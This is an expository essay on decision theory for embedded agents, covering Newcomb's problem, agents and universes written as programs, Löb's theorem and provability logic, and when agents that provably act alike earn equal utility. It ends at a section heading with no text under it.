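# Embedding actions and embedding agents: when equal behaviour earns equal utility

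## Agents, environments and programs that reason about each other

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. A decision problem describes those actions and the agent's environment, which turns its choice into an outcome. The agent's utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is for it. In most models the environment responds only to the action, so two agents that take the same action receive the same utility, however they chose it. Since about 2010 a small group of researchers, several of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked with models in which the environment contains the agent's decision procedure. The environment may run the procedure, predict its output or inspect its text, so two agents that take the same action can receive quite different utilities.

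To embed an action is to model the environment as a function of the action alone, while to embed an agent is to model the environment as something that contains the procedure behind the action. In a school examination, for example, a machine that scans ticked boxes gives equal marks to equal answer sheets, but an examiner who reads the working may give less for a lucky guess. The question is when two agents that behave alike, or that provably behave alike, must earn the same utility. "Provably" matters because these environments often predict an agent by proving theorems about it, and mathematical logic limits what such proofs can establish.

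### The agent outside the world and the agent inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, which lets him imagine any sequence of presses, compare the results and pick the best. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

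Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence. Her environment includes the fact of what she will do, and she is not given a function from her actions to results. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) notes that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, and that it is unclear what it means to ask about the others.

The usual mathematics of choice fits Alexei. The agent is given a function *f* and must find the action *a* that maximises *f*(*a*). AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner, extends this to an agent that does not know which environment it faces. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it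 considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".

An embedded agent, as Demski and Garrabrant describe it, has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. They warn against treating these as separate conditions. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain a second copy of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output enters the world. Real hardware can also blur the boundary between agent and environment. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

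Much of the literature on embedded agency concerns agents' size and self-improvement. For comparing agents that act alike, the important point is that the environment is not given as a function of the action. Without such a function, nothing yet guarantees that equal actions lead to equal results.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes before an agent, who may take both or only the second. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the second box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

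One argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so whatever the second box holds, taking the first as well adds $1,000. Causal decision theory, which values an act by what it brings about, recommends taking both for this reason. The opposing argument is that agents who take only the second box end up richer. If the predictor never errs, they leave with $1,000,000, while agents who take both leave with $1,000. The conflict remains even if the predictor is right only nine times in ten, because agents who take only the second box then average $900,000, while those who take both average $101,000.

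The simplest explanation for the predictor's success is that it has a copy of the agent's decision procedure and runs it, or proves something about it, before filling the boxes. The prediction and the agent's action then depend on the same procedure, which occurs twice in the problem.

### A universe and an agent written as programs

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, made this picture precise by writing both parts as computer programs. In the notation that became usual, A() is the agent and U() is the universe. A() returns a number that stands for an action. U() calls A() somewhere in its own text and returns the utility. A very small universe might be:

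```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 3
    return 2
```

Neither A() nor U() takes an input or uses randomness. Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes the same set-up as an agent algorithm in a deterministic, known universe. A() has access to the source code of both programs, and its task is to make U() return as high a value as possible.

An engineer who controls a furnace has an explicit formula for temperature as a function of the fuel valve. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, points out that the agent A() has no such formula for U(), because U() is a program without parameters, and its code already determines its output. The agent can "control" that output only in the sense that the output depends logically on what A() returns, and A() has to work out this dependence from the code.

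Slepnev's agent reasons about the programs without running them. Running U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and neither program would ever return a value. From the text of the small universe above, a few lines of logic prove the theorem "if A() = 1 then U() = 3", with no need to know how A() works. The agent looks for theorems of the form "if A() = *a* then U() = *u*" and returns the action paired with the highest utility. It searches only for proofs of limited length, so the search always ends and A() returns a value.

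Proof search has another advantage when U() contains a rewritten copy of the agent under a different name, with no visible call to A(). Soares and Fallenstein observe that a general search needs no separate method for finding such copies, since some proof may identify the copy and show what follows from it. Any limit on proof length is arbitrary, so theoretical work often replaces it with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program eventually stops. An agent can find out whether X has a proof by asking the oracle about a program that searches for one and stops only if it finds it. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) uses this approach. UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose the best policy, a plan that assigns an action to every possible observation, and then follow it. No machine could run an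 agent with a halting oracle, but the model serves to define what a good choice is.

A() also needs a way to refer to its own source code. It can't simply contain its full text as a quotation, because that quotation would have to contain another quotation of the full text, and so on. Quining solves this problem, as an English sentence can illustrate: *Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows the instruction produces the instruction itself. The text contains a recipe and a quotation of the recipe, and applying the recipe to the quotation rebuilds the whole text. By a theorem of Hartley Rogers, a program that does any computable thing with its own source code can always be written this way.

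Quining also fixes, by stipulation, what counts as the agent. *Identity and quining in UDT* describes quining as how an updateless agent determines which parts of the universe its decision affects. The post also raises the question of which decision theory an agent should use if it has no access to its source code, as seems to be true of humans.

### What arithmetic can prove about programs

The proofs need a system of axioms, usually Peano arithmetic (PA). PA is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, consisting of basic facts about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, together with mathematical induction. It applies to agents that are programs because a program is a finite text, and one can code any finite text as a number, so that "A() returns 1" becomes a statement of arithmetic. Proofs are also finite texts, and checking a proof is mechanical, so "some number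 codes a PA proof of X" is a statement of arithmetic too. Logicians abbreviate it as □X.

"PA proves X" is a claim about PA made from outside. □X is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA may or may not be able to prove. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives three conditions that connect the two:

1. If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
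2. PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
3. PA proves □X → □□X.

The first condition holds because PA can verify any particular proof. The second holds because combining a proof of X → Y with a proof of X gives a proof of Y. The third is the first condition formalized inside PA, and a full verification takes about a dozen pages.

The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed falsehood, such as "0 is not equal to 0". PA is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses this in arithmetic. PA is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Nearly all results about proof-based agents assume soundness, which is stronger than consistency. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931).

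The theorem gives an example of a system that is consistent but unsound. PA cannot refute □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent, so adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom produces a consistent system with a false axiom. The difference between inconsistency and unsoundness is easy to overlook. Slepnev's 2011 post considers an agent that does whatever the formal system proves it will not do, and the first version concluded that such a proof would make the system inconsistent. After a reader objected, Slepnev changed the word to "unsound".

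Gödel's theorem also limits what an agent can foresee about itself. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that even one sentence is unprovable would also prove the system consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it can never prove that a sentence is unprovable in PA. In the discussion under his 2010 post, Slepnev applies this to an agent that tries to prove which action it will take. The agent would have to show that its search will not find another proof of a higher utility, which amounts to assuming that its own proof checker is consistent.

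### Löb's theorem

PA does not prove □X → X, "if X is provable then X is true", for every sentence X. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA proves □X → X only when it also proves X.

The proof adapts a paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true; then what it asserts holds, and since S is true, Santa Claus exists. That argument derived the existence of Santa Claus from the truth of S, which is exactly what S asserts. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument puts provability where the paradox has truth. Arithmetic has its own counterpart of quining, the diagonal lemma, and it supplies a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → X). Suppose also that PA proves □X → X. Then:

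1. If S is provable, so is □S → X, because S is provably equivalent to it. If S is provable, □S is provable as well, by the third condition. Combining these, PA proves □S → □X.
2. With the assumption □X → X, PA proves □S → X.
3. But □S → X is equivalent to S, so PA proves S.
4. By the first condition PA proves □S, and by step 2 it proves X.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. The sentence ¬□⊥ means the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proved it, PA would also prove ⊥ by Löb's theorem.

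In the introduction reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire says that the theorem, though about arithmetic, matters to decision theory because it captures the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. Two toy programs illustrate this, both of which can query an oracle about whether PA proves a given sentence.

- H() asks whether PA proves "H() = 1". If so it returns 1, and otherwise 2.
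- G() asks whether PA proves "G() = 1". If so it returns 2, and otherwise 1.

PA can prove from the code of H() that H() = 1 if and only if □(H() = 1). The implication from □(H() = 1) to H() = 1 is the premise of Löb's theorem, so PA proves H() = 1, the oracle confirms this, and H() returns 1. Leon Henkin raised the corresponding question about sentences in 1952, asking whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem showed that it is.

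G() is the program version of Gödel's construction. If PA proved G() = 1, it would also prove that this proof exists and therefore, from the code, that G() returns 2, which is a contradiction. If PA is consistent, then, it has no proof that G() = 1, so G() returns 1.

H() and G() behave identically, but PA cannot prove that they return the same value. PA can prove that H() = 1, so if it could also prove that H() = G(), it could prove that G() = 1, which it cannot. An environment that assigns utility according to what PA can prove about the agent may therefore assign different utilities to H() and G().

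### The logic of provability

Arguments like these use only the general behaviour of □, not facts about particular numbers. A small formal logic, Gödel–Löb logic (GL), captures that behaviour completely. It has letters *p*, *q*, … that stand for arbitrary sentences, the ordinary connectives, and □. GL extends ordinary propositional logic with the rule that one may put a box in front of any theorem, the principle □(*p* → *q*) → (□*p* → □*q*), and Löb's theorem in its internal form, □(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*. It does not include the principle □*p* → *p*, because adding that as an axiom would make GL inconsistent.

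*A primer on provability logic*, written for people who study proof-based agents, relies on two results. The first is that every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA when its letters are replaced with any arithmetic sentences. The second is the converse, which Robert Solovay proved in 1976: if every such replacement turns a formula into a theorem of PA, then the formula is a theorem of GL. GL is also decidable, meaning that a computer can determine whether any given formula is a theorem, though the general problem is hard enough that long formulas may be impractical to check.

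The theory of agents relies heavily on a substitution rule. If GL proves φ ↔ ψ, then replacing ψ with φ anywhere in a formula, even inside boxes, gives a provably equivalent formula. The same holds for arithmetic sentences. Suppose a third program C() is a disguised copy of H(), and PA proves that C() = 1 if and only if H() = 1. By the first two conditions on □, PA then proves □(C() = 1) ↔ □(H() = 1), so a predictor that relies on PA proofs reaches the same conclusion about both programs.

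A true equivalence between two sentences does not guarantee that one can replace the other inside a box. "H() = 1" and "G() = 1" are both true, so they are equivalent in the everyday sense, but only the first has a proof. Replacing the first with the second inside a box can therefore turn a true sentence into a false one. The form of the rule inside GL requires the equivalence to be provable as well as true. If φ ↔ ψ meets both conditions, then *F*(φ) ↔ *F*(ψ) for every formula *F*.

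The other fact, the fixed point theorem, concerns circular definitions. A formula is modalized in *p* if every occurrence of *p* is inside a box, and fully modalized if this holds for all its letters. For example, □*p* ∨ *q* is modalized in *p* but not in *q*. If φ(*p*) is modalized in *p*, then some formula ψ that does not contain *p* solves the equation *p* ↔ φ(*p*). Any two solutions are provably equivalent, even among all the sentences of arithmetic. A computer can find ψ from φ. The theorem also covers systems of equations in several unknowns.

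For H(), the equation *p* ↔ □*p* has the solution "true", which is Löb's theorem again. For G(), the equation *p* ↔ ¬□*p* has the solution ¬□⊥, so "G() = 1" is provably equivalent to the consistency of PA. Without the boxes, the first equation would be *p* ↔ *p*, which every sentence solves, and the second would be *p* ↔ ¬*p*, which no sentence solves.

The theorem gives a definite answer where simulation looped forever. Take the small universe from above, which returns 3 if A() = 1 and 2 otherwise, and let A() return 1 if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 3", and 2 if it does not. Write *a* for "A() = 1" and *u* for "U() = 3". The agent's code gives *a* ↔ □(*a* → *u*), and the universe's code gives *u* ↔ *a*. The substitution rule allows *a* to replace *u* inside the box, which gives *a* ↔ □(*a* → *a*). PA proves *a* → *a* because it is a tautology, so □(*a* → *a*) is true, and therefore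 *a* is true. The agent returns 1 and the universe returns 3.

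## Two ways to put a decision-maker into a model

We start with a finite set of actions, such as 1 and 2, and a class of agent programs, each of which eventually stops and returns one of those actions. A model that embeds an action is a function E from actions to utilities, so the action *a* earns E(*a*). A model that embeds an agent is a function U from agent programs to utilities, so the program A earns U(A).

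As code, U is a universe program that takes an agent as its only parameter. Filling in a particular agent leaves a program with no parameters, which is the U() of Slepnev's model.

One can turn any E into a U by running the agent and applying E to the action it returns, so that U(A) = E(A()). The reverse is not always possible. Suppose U assigns 10 to every agent with fewer than a hundred characters of source code and 0 to every other agent. If a short program and a long one both return 1, E(1) would have to be both 10 and 0, so no E can produce this U.

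### Policies in between

In many decision problems, the agent observes something before it acts. The environment may then respond to the agent's whole policy, regardless of the procedure that produced it. Such a model is a function from policies to utilities, so its input contains more information than E's and less than U's.

For example, suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million there. An agent that takes only the second box whatever it sees will find the million and leave with it. Another agent takes only the second box if that box is empty, but would take both if it saw the million. It finds the second box empty and leaves with nothing. Both agents take one box, but their earnings differ by a million because of what the other agent would have done if it had seen the million.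 Two agents with the same policy would still earn the same amount.

Unless agents can randomise, a policy with nothing to observe is a single action, and the distinction disappears. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses "policy" for the probabilities with which an agent picks its actions. Its decision problems contain "dependants", which are parts of the environment such as a predictor or a twin. A dependence function F computes each dependant's probabilities from the agent's. If F leaves the probabilities unchanged, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is right three times in four puts the million in the box with probability 1/4 + *p*/2, where *p* is the agent's probability of taking one box. Taking one box for certain is then worth $750,000 on average, and taking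 both for certain is worth $251,000. An agent that tossed a coin and took one box had a 1/2 chance of finding the million, compared with 3/4 for an agent that was certain to take one box, although both did the same thing.

Some of these models translate exactly into programs that call the agent. The predictor in the example could toss a coin, fill the box at random on heads, and on tails run the agent and fill the box only if the agent takes one box in that run. Cooper and colleagues also describe a twin who cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³ when the agent cooperates with probability *p*. A program can reproduce this by running the agent three times, then taking the majority action with probability 5/6 and the opposite action with probability 1/6. An exact translation exists essentially only if F is a polynomial of a particular kind. For a twin who cooperates with probability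 √(0.8*p* + 0.1), simulations can come arbitrarily close but never match it exactly.

### Newcomb's problem in code

Let 1 stand for taking only the second box and 2 for taking both. If the predictor has already filled the boxes, it seems natural to treat the contents of the second box as a fixed number:

```
def E(action):
    box2 = 1000000      # or 0, already settled
    if action == 1:
        return box2
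    return box2 + 1000
```

If the predictor works by running the agent, the universe program calls A() twice:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:        # the prediction
        box2 = 1000000
    else:
        box2 = 0
    if A() == 1:        # the choice
        return box2
    return box2 + 1000
```

| Model | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| E, second box full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| E, second box empty | 0 | 1,000 |
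| U, agent called at both places | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes gains 1,000 under E, whatever the second box holds, but loses 999,000 under U. The programs do the same arithmetic and differ only in where a change of action enters. In E, the change replaces the choice and leaves the prediction as it was, while in U it replaces the agent, which changes the output at both calls, the prediction and the choice.

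E and U match on what each agent actually receives. E gives 1,000,000 to an agent that takes one box, which it finds full, and 1,000 to an agent that takes both, since that box is then empty. No program in the slot ever receives the other two amounts in E, 1,001,000 and 0. They are what an agent would have received if something had changed its choice after the prediction and left everything else alone.

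Statisticians can state that question exactly using structural-equation models, which Sjölander (2026) applies to decision problems in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Each variable in these models has an assignment that computes it from its causes and a random term. An intervention deletes the act's assignment and substitutes a constant for the act wherever it affects another variable. Everything upstream of the act keeps its value. Setting the act to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. This property is called consistency, and the agreement between E and U on each agent's actual action is an instance of it.

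Sjölander's running example is the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Making someone smoke does not alter their genes, so it is right to hold the lesion fixed. Holding the prediction fixed in Newcomb's problem leaves out the fact that the predictor, unlike the lesion, runs the agent's decision procedure or predicts its output.

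*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes the same distinction. Functional decision theory places a decision procedure inside the causal model and evaluates the procedure's possible outputs. It gives the same advice as causal decision theory (CDT) if only the action depends on the procedure, but the advice can differ if a prediction depends on it too. Demski and Garrabrant describe such cases as worlds with several roughly "you-shaped pieces", whereas an ordinary problem has one.

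Sjölander's models also include a variable D for the decision theory an agent follows. He judges a theory by imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow it. Changing D is more like changing the agent in U than changing the action in E, because it can change everything downstream of D.

The same difference arises without a predictor. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) works through a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If we hold the opponent fixed, cooperating with probability *p*, the expected utility is 2*p* for cooperation and 2*p* + 1 for defection. If we instead change the program they share, both players' actions change together, so cooperation yields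 2 and defection yields 1.

Taking one box can also come out best when the action is changed at only one place. An agent facing a predictor who runs simulations may wonder whether it is itself the simulation. Cooper and colleagues work out the case in which it thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If it is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the box; if it is the real agent, taking one box forgoes $1,000. Taking one box therefore comes out $499,500 ahead on average, even under CDT. On this view the agent influences either the prediction or the choice and doesn't know which, whereas in U a change of agent alters both.

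### A program with nothing to vary

Slepnev's original formulation of Newcomb's problem, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, has the same two calls. The theorems "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000" follow from the universe's code without using the agent's own code. A reader asked what the search for proofs added, since one could replace every call to the agent with a constant, run the result, and pick the constant that gives the most. Slepnev conceded that the difference was not large. His aim had been to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider alternatives. But he named one case where the simpler method falls short, which is when the universe calls another program that provably returns the same value as the agent.

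Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* is largely about that case. Replace each call to the agent in U() with the agent's code, and nothing in the resulting text is a control variable. Now let the predictor use a program of its own:

```
def U():
    if A2() == 1:       # the prediction
        box2 = 1000000
    else:
        box2 = 0
    if A() == 1:        # the choice
        return box2
    return box2 + 1000
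```

A2() returns the same value as A(), and the agent knows this, but the two programs need not look alike. Anyone who assumes the agent controls only the visible call to A() will hold A2() fixed and get the payoffs of E. This mistake is even easier to make if the universe is a function U(action) that receives the agent's choice as a parameter and still calls A2() for the prediction. The dependence through the parameter is then explicit, while the equally important dependence through A2() is hidden. Nesov calls this "explicit dependence bias". He recommends substituting A() for the parameter, ignoring where the substitution was made, and working out from scratch how the outcome depends on the agent.

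In the comments he adds that the predictor and the player might both be programs that look nothing like the agent's own copy of its code. The agent then appears nowhere in the text of U(), but the outcome still depends on what it decides, as long as all these programs return the same value. Another reader suggests that if only the computed result matters, the universe is better described as a function than as a program. Nesov disagrees because the agent can reason about its influence only from the way the program defines its output.

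*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) gives a version of this in arithmetic, without programs. The agent is a sentence A, and the outcome is a sentence O that is true if things go well. The agent's rule is A ↔ □(A → O), which means that A is true exactly when PA proves that A implies O.

If O is A itself, the rule becomes A ↔ □(A → A). PA proves the tautology A → A, so A and O are both true. If O is ¬A, the good outcome requires A to be false, and the rule becomes A ↔ □(A → ¬A), which simplifies to A ↔ □¬A. Its solution is □⊥, the claim that PA is inconsistent. Assuming PA is consistent, A is false and O is true. The same rule therefore produces the good outcome in opposite environments, although neither A nor O has a free variable that anyone could adjust.

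### How an agent finds itself in the code

Suppose PA proves that A2() = A() in Nesov's universe. If A() = 1, then A2() = 1, so the second box holds 1,000,000 and U() = 1,000,000. If A() = 2, then A2() = 2, so the second box is empty and U() = 1,000. PA proves both implications, and the proof-searching agent returns 1. In a comment on cousin_it's post, Abram Demski remarks that this kind of agent treats any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy and, unlike AIXI, needs no special interface with the universe.

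By contrast, an agent that looks for literal copies of its own code finds only one, at the choice, and tries each action there. It treats A2() as an unrelated program with some fixed output, so taking both boxes comes out 1,000 ahead whatever that output is, and the agent returns 2. But A2() returns the same value as the agent, so it also returns 2 and the second box is empty. The agent leaves with 1,000, which is 999,000 less than it would have received if it had recognised that the two programs return the same value.

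Drawing the dependence as a diagram is similarly difficult. One could give the agent's algorithm its own node in a graph, with arrows to every place that uses its output, and then change that node, whereas CDT would change the action. Soares and Fallenstein point out that whoever draws the graph must first recognise the algorithm wherever it occurs, even if it is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Inexact copies are harder still. If an opponent does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise, the opponent's action needs one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. Even with the nodes in place, it is unclear how a change to one algorithm should affect others that correlate with it but never refer to it.

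Proof search doesn't require drawing the graph, but it can use only the equations it can prove. H() and G() both return 1, but PA cannot prove that they are equal, so an agent that relies on PA can't substitute one for the other.

Nesov's universe also doesn't specify why A2() agrees with A(). The predictor might translate whichever agent it faces, or A2() might be a fixed program that happens to agree with this particular agent. For an agent that takes one box, both explanations can produce the same U(), character for character, so an agent that reasons from the text must treat them alike. The results differ if the agent is replaced with a program that always takes both boxes. That program gets 1,000 if the predictor translates its subject, but 1,001,000 if A2() is fixed, because the second box is still full.

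*Identity and quining in UDT* builds a decision problem, the "anti-Newcomb problem", around the fixed predictor. The predictor, customarily called Omega, ignores the player and simulates what an updateless agent would do in the player's place. An updateless agent recognises its own procedure in the simulation, takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while a CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. According to the post, the updateless agent is mistaken to identify itself by its source code alone, when it should also use information about its origin. Someone who builds an AI to control a robot knows where the AI is, and it's not obvious why the AI should regard other things as itself just because they share its code.

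The post's remedy is to have the agent reason from the position of its "precursor", the program or programmer that built it. The precursor can't affect what Omega simulates, so it would want a successor that takes both boxes. A reader objected that agents which identify themselves by origin would no longer cooperate with their own copies, and that such cooperation is a main attraction of the source-code approach. The author replied that two such agents still cooperate if their precursors are symmetric, because the output of one precursor then determines the output of the other.

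The remedy has a drawback, though. If Omega simulates an agent that follows the new theory, the theory's followers take both boxes and leave with $1,000. Another reader found this absurd, since they could have had $1,000,000 by taking one box. The author answered that the right decision algorithm is the one a rational precursor should build, and that no choice of successor changes the simulation. Both calculated correctly, but they disagreed about whether the simulation is part of what the agent decides, which the text of U() does not specify.

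### When the action is all that matters

In some environments, knowing an agent's action is enough to work out its utility. There is a function *f* such that U(A) = *f*(A()) for every agent A in the class if and only if any two agents in the class that take the same action receive the same utility.

One direction is immediate. If U(A) = *f*(A()) for every agent, and A() = B(), then U(A) = *f*(A()) = *f*(B()) = U(B).

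Conversely, suppose that agents that return the same action always earn the same utility. For each action *a*, let C*ₐ* be the constant agent that returns *a* without deliberating, and define *f*(*a*) as U(C*ₐ*). Take any agent A, and let *a* be the action it returns. C*ₐ* also returns *a*, so by assumption U(A) = U(C*ₐ*) = *f*(*a*) = *f*(A()).

Newcomb's problem with two calls to A() passes this test, with *f*(1) = 1,000,000 and *f*(2) = 1,000, because the universe contains the agent's whole procedure but uses only its output. The payoff is therefore a function of the action, and the disagreement over this version of the problem is about whether an agent should consult *f*, which comes from changing the agent, or E, which comes from changing the choice while holding the prediction fixed.

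Now suppose that the predictor fills the second box only if PA proves A() = 1. The constant agent that returns 1 gets 1,000,000, because the proof is trivial. G() also returns 1, but PA cannot prove this if PA is consistent, so the box is empty and G() gets nothing. The reduction therefore fails, and although one can still compute U(C*ₐ*) for each action, the result describes constant agents and may be wrong about other agents. Even where the reduction holds, PA may be unable to prove that it does, which matters to agents that reason in PA.

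The proof assumes that the class contains a constant agent for every action. Without constant agents, the condition can hold trivially. Suppose the class contains only one agent, which always takes one box. Then no two agents in the class take the same action and earn different amounts, so the condition holds, but *f*(2) is undetermined. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* similarly argues that, since an updateless agent always takes one box in Newcomb's problem, it hardly makes sense to ask what it would have scored by taking two. Someone who evaluates the problem from outside can compare several consistent cases. *f* only needs the class to contain at least one agent that takes each action, whether or not that agent is constant. Constant agents guarantee this, and they make *f* easy to compute because we can put each one in the slot and run the universe.

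An agent inside the universe may be unable to do this, because it sees U() with the slot already filled. In the discussion under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, one participant granted that the agent cannot see where the world ends and the agent begins, but said that people studying the problem can. Otherwise, the participant added, it would be unclear what a decision problem meant. People studying the problem can therefore put different agents in the slot and compare what the universe returns.

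The same argument applies to policies if lookup tables replace constant agents. A lookup table lists one action for each possible observation and does nothing else. If U gives equal utility to all agents with the same policy, then U is a function of the policy, and its value for each policy is the utility of the matching table. The class of agents must now be far larger, because *k* actions and *n* observations give *kⁿ* policies. A table for a realistic range of observations would also be astronomically large.

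In 2018 the forum user Nisan described a related set-up in *An environment for studying counterfactuals*. For each available action, the agent reports a probability distribution over the utility it expects from that action, rather than submitting an action or its program. The environment usually takes the action with the highest expected utility according to these reports, but in a small fraction of cases it takes an exploratory action instead. The agent also receives a prior that accurately describes its own behaviour, including its response to that prior. A fixed-point theorem shows that this circular requirement can be met.

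Nisan judges an agent by the utility it gets and by the accuracy of its forecast for the action actually taken. Two agents can therefore prompt the same actions but score differently because one forecasts better. Exploration partly serves the same purpose as the constant agents. It gives a positive probability to actions the agent would otherwise avoid, so the agent can work out their consequences by ordinary conditional probability. But the agent also receives an observation from which it can infer whether exploration is about to happen. If it updates on that observation, some actions have probability zero again, and it can no longer work out their consequences this way.

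## When equal behaviour guarantees equal utility

An environment reduces to a function of the action exactly when any two agents that take the same action earn the same utility. But two agents can be alike in more than one sense. They may have identical source code. PA may prove that they take the same action, even if their code looks nothing alike. Or they may take the same action without any proof of this in PA.

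Agents with the same source code provably take the same action, because A() = A() is an instance of *x* = *x*. Agents that provably take the same action actually do take the same action, because PA is sound. Neither implication works in reverse. Adding a comment to H() changes its code but not its output, and PA proves that the output is the same. H() and G() both return 1, but PA cannot prove that they agree.

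An environment *respects* one of these relations if any two agents related by it earn the same utility. Every function from agent programs to utilities respects the relation of having the same source code, since the same program is the same input. Only extensional problems respect the relation of in fact taking the same action. The relation of provably taking the same action lies between these two, and a large class of environments respects it, including many that predict the agent.

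### Agents and problems as formulas

Benja Fallenstein defined this class by writing agents and universes as formulas of GL, the logic of provability. An agent with *m* actions is a list of formulas A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ means "the agent takes action *i*". The formulas contain no propositional variables, so each is a definite claim about arithmetic, and GL must prove that exactly one of them is true. A universe is a similar list U₁, …, Uₙ, where Uⱼ means "the *j*-th best outcome occurs".

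A decision problem P is a universe with a slot for an agent. Its formulas contain letters that stand for the agent's actions, and replacing those letters with a particular agent's formulas produces a universe. A decision theory T is an agent with a slot for a universe. Every letter in T must be inside a box, but letters in P need not be. The universe may run the agent, but the agent can access only what is provable about the universe.

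Putting T and P together gives two circular equations, A ↔ T(U) and U ↔ P(A). Substituting the second into the first gives A ↔ T(P(A)), where every A on the right is inside a box. The fixed point theorem then gives a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. The equations therefore determine the agent's behaviour, but they determine its utility only if P assigns the same outcome to provably equivalent agents.

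For example, in Newcomb's problem, let *a* mean "the agent takes one box". The predictor may run the agent, or it may fill the second box only if PA proves *a*.

| Outcome | Predictor runs the agent | Predictor relies on a PA proof |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | *a* ∧ ¬*a* | □*a* ∧ ¬*a* |
| $1,000,000 | *a* ∧ *a* | □*a* ∧ *a* |
| $1,000 | ¬*a* ∧ ¬*a* | ¬□*a* ∧ ¬*a* |
| $0 | ¬*a* ∧ *a* | ¬□*a* ∧ *a* |

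If the predictor runs the agent, the formulas for $1,001,000 and $0 are contradictions, so neither outcome can occur. If the predictor relies on proofs instead, none of the four formulas is a contradiction. The soundness of PA still rules out $1,001,000, but $0 is possible, and G() receives $0.

With two actions and two outcomes, one formula is enough for each list. Below, *a* means that the agent acts, and P(*a*) means that it gets the better outcome, or "earns the reward".

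### Problems that depend only on the action

A problem P is extensional if the following holds for all agents *a* and *b*:

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (P(*a*) ↔ P(*b*))

In words, if two agents do the same thing, they get the same outcome. P is *provably* extensional if GL proves this formula. For longer lists of actions and outcomes, each ↔ abbreviates a conjunction of equivalences, one for each item.

The proof is easy if *a* occurs in P only outside boxes. P(*a*) then combines *a* with other fixed formulas using "and", "or" and "not", so its truth value depends only on whether *a* is true. If *a* and *b* have the same truth value, P(*a*) and P(*b*) do too. The extensionality formula is therefore a tautology, so GL proves it. This case includes Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent.

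P may still contain boxes, as long as the agent in the slot does not occur inside them. The anti-Newcomb problem has this form, as do the "evil" problems researchers build to defeat one particular decision theory.

There is also a converse. Write ⊤ for a fixed truth, such as "0 = 0", so that ⊤ and ⊥ represent the agent that always acts and the agent that never does. If GL proves the extensionality formula for P, one can put each of them in place of *b*:

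- *a* → (P(*a*) ↔ P(⊤))
- ¬*a* → (P(*a*) ↔ P(⊥))

Together these give

P(*a*) ↔ (*a* ∧ P(⊤)) ∨ (¬*a* ∧ P(⊥)).

On the right-hand side, *a* occurs only outside boxes, so every provably extensional problem is provably equivalent to one that runs the agent and looks up the result. As with programs, the two entries of the function *f* are the outcomes of the constant agents, here P(⊤) and P(⊥).

The entries may still be hard to work out. Let P(*a*) be *a* ↔ ¬□⊥, which rewards acting if PA is consistent and not acting if PA is inconsistent. This problem is provably extensional, and acting earns the reward, but PA cannot prove this about acting.

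### Why provably equal agents earn the same

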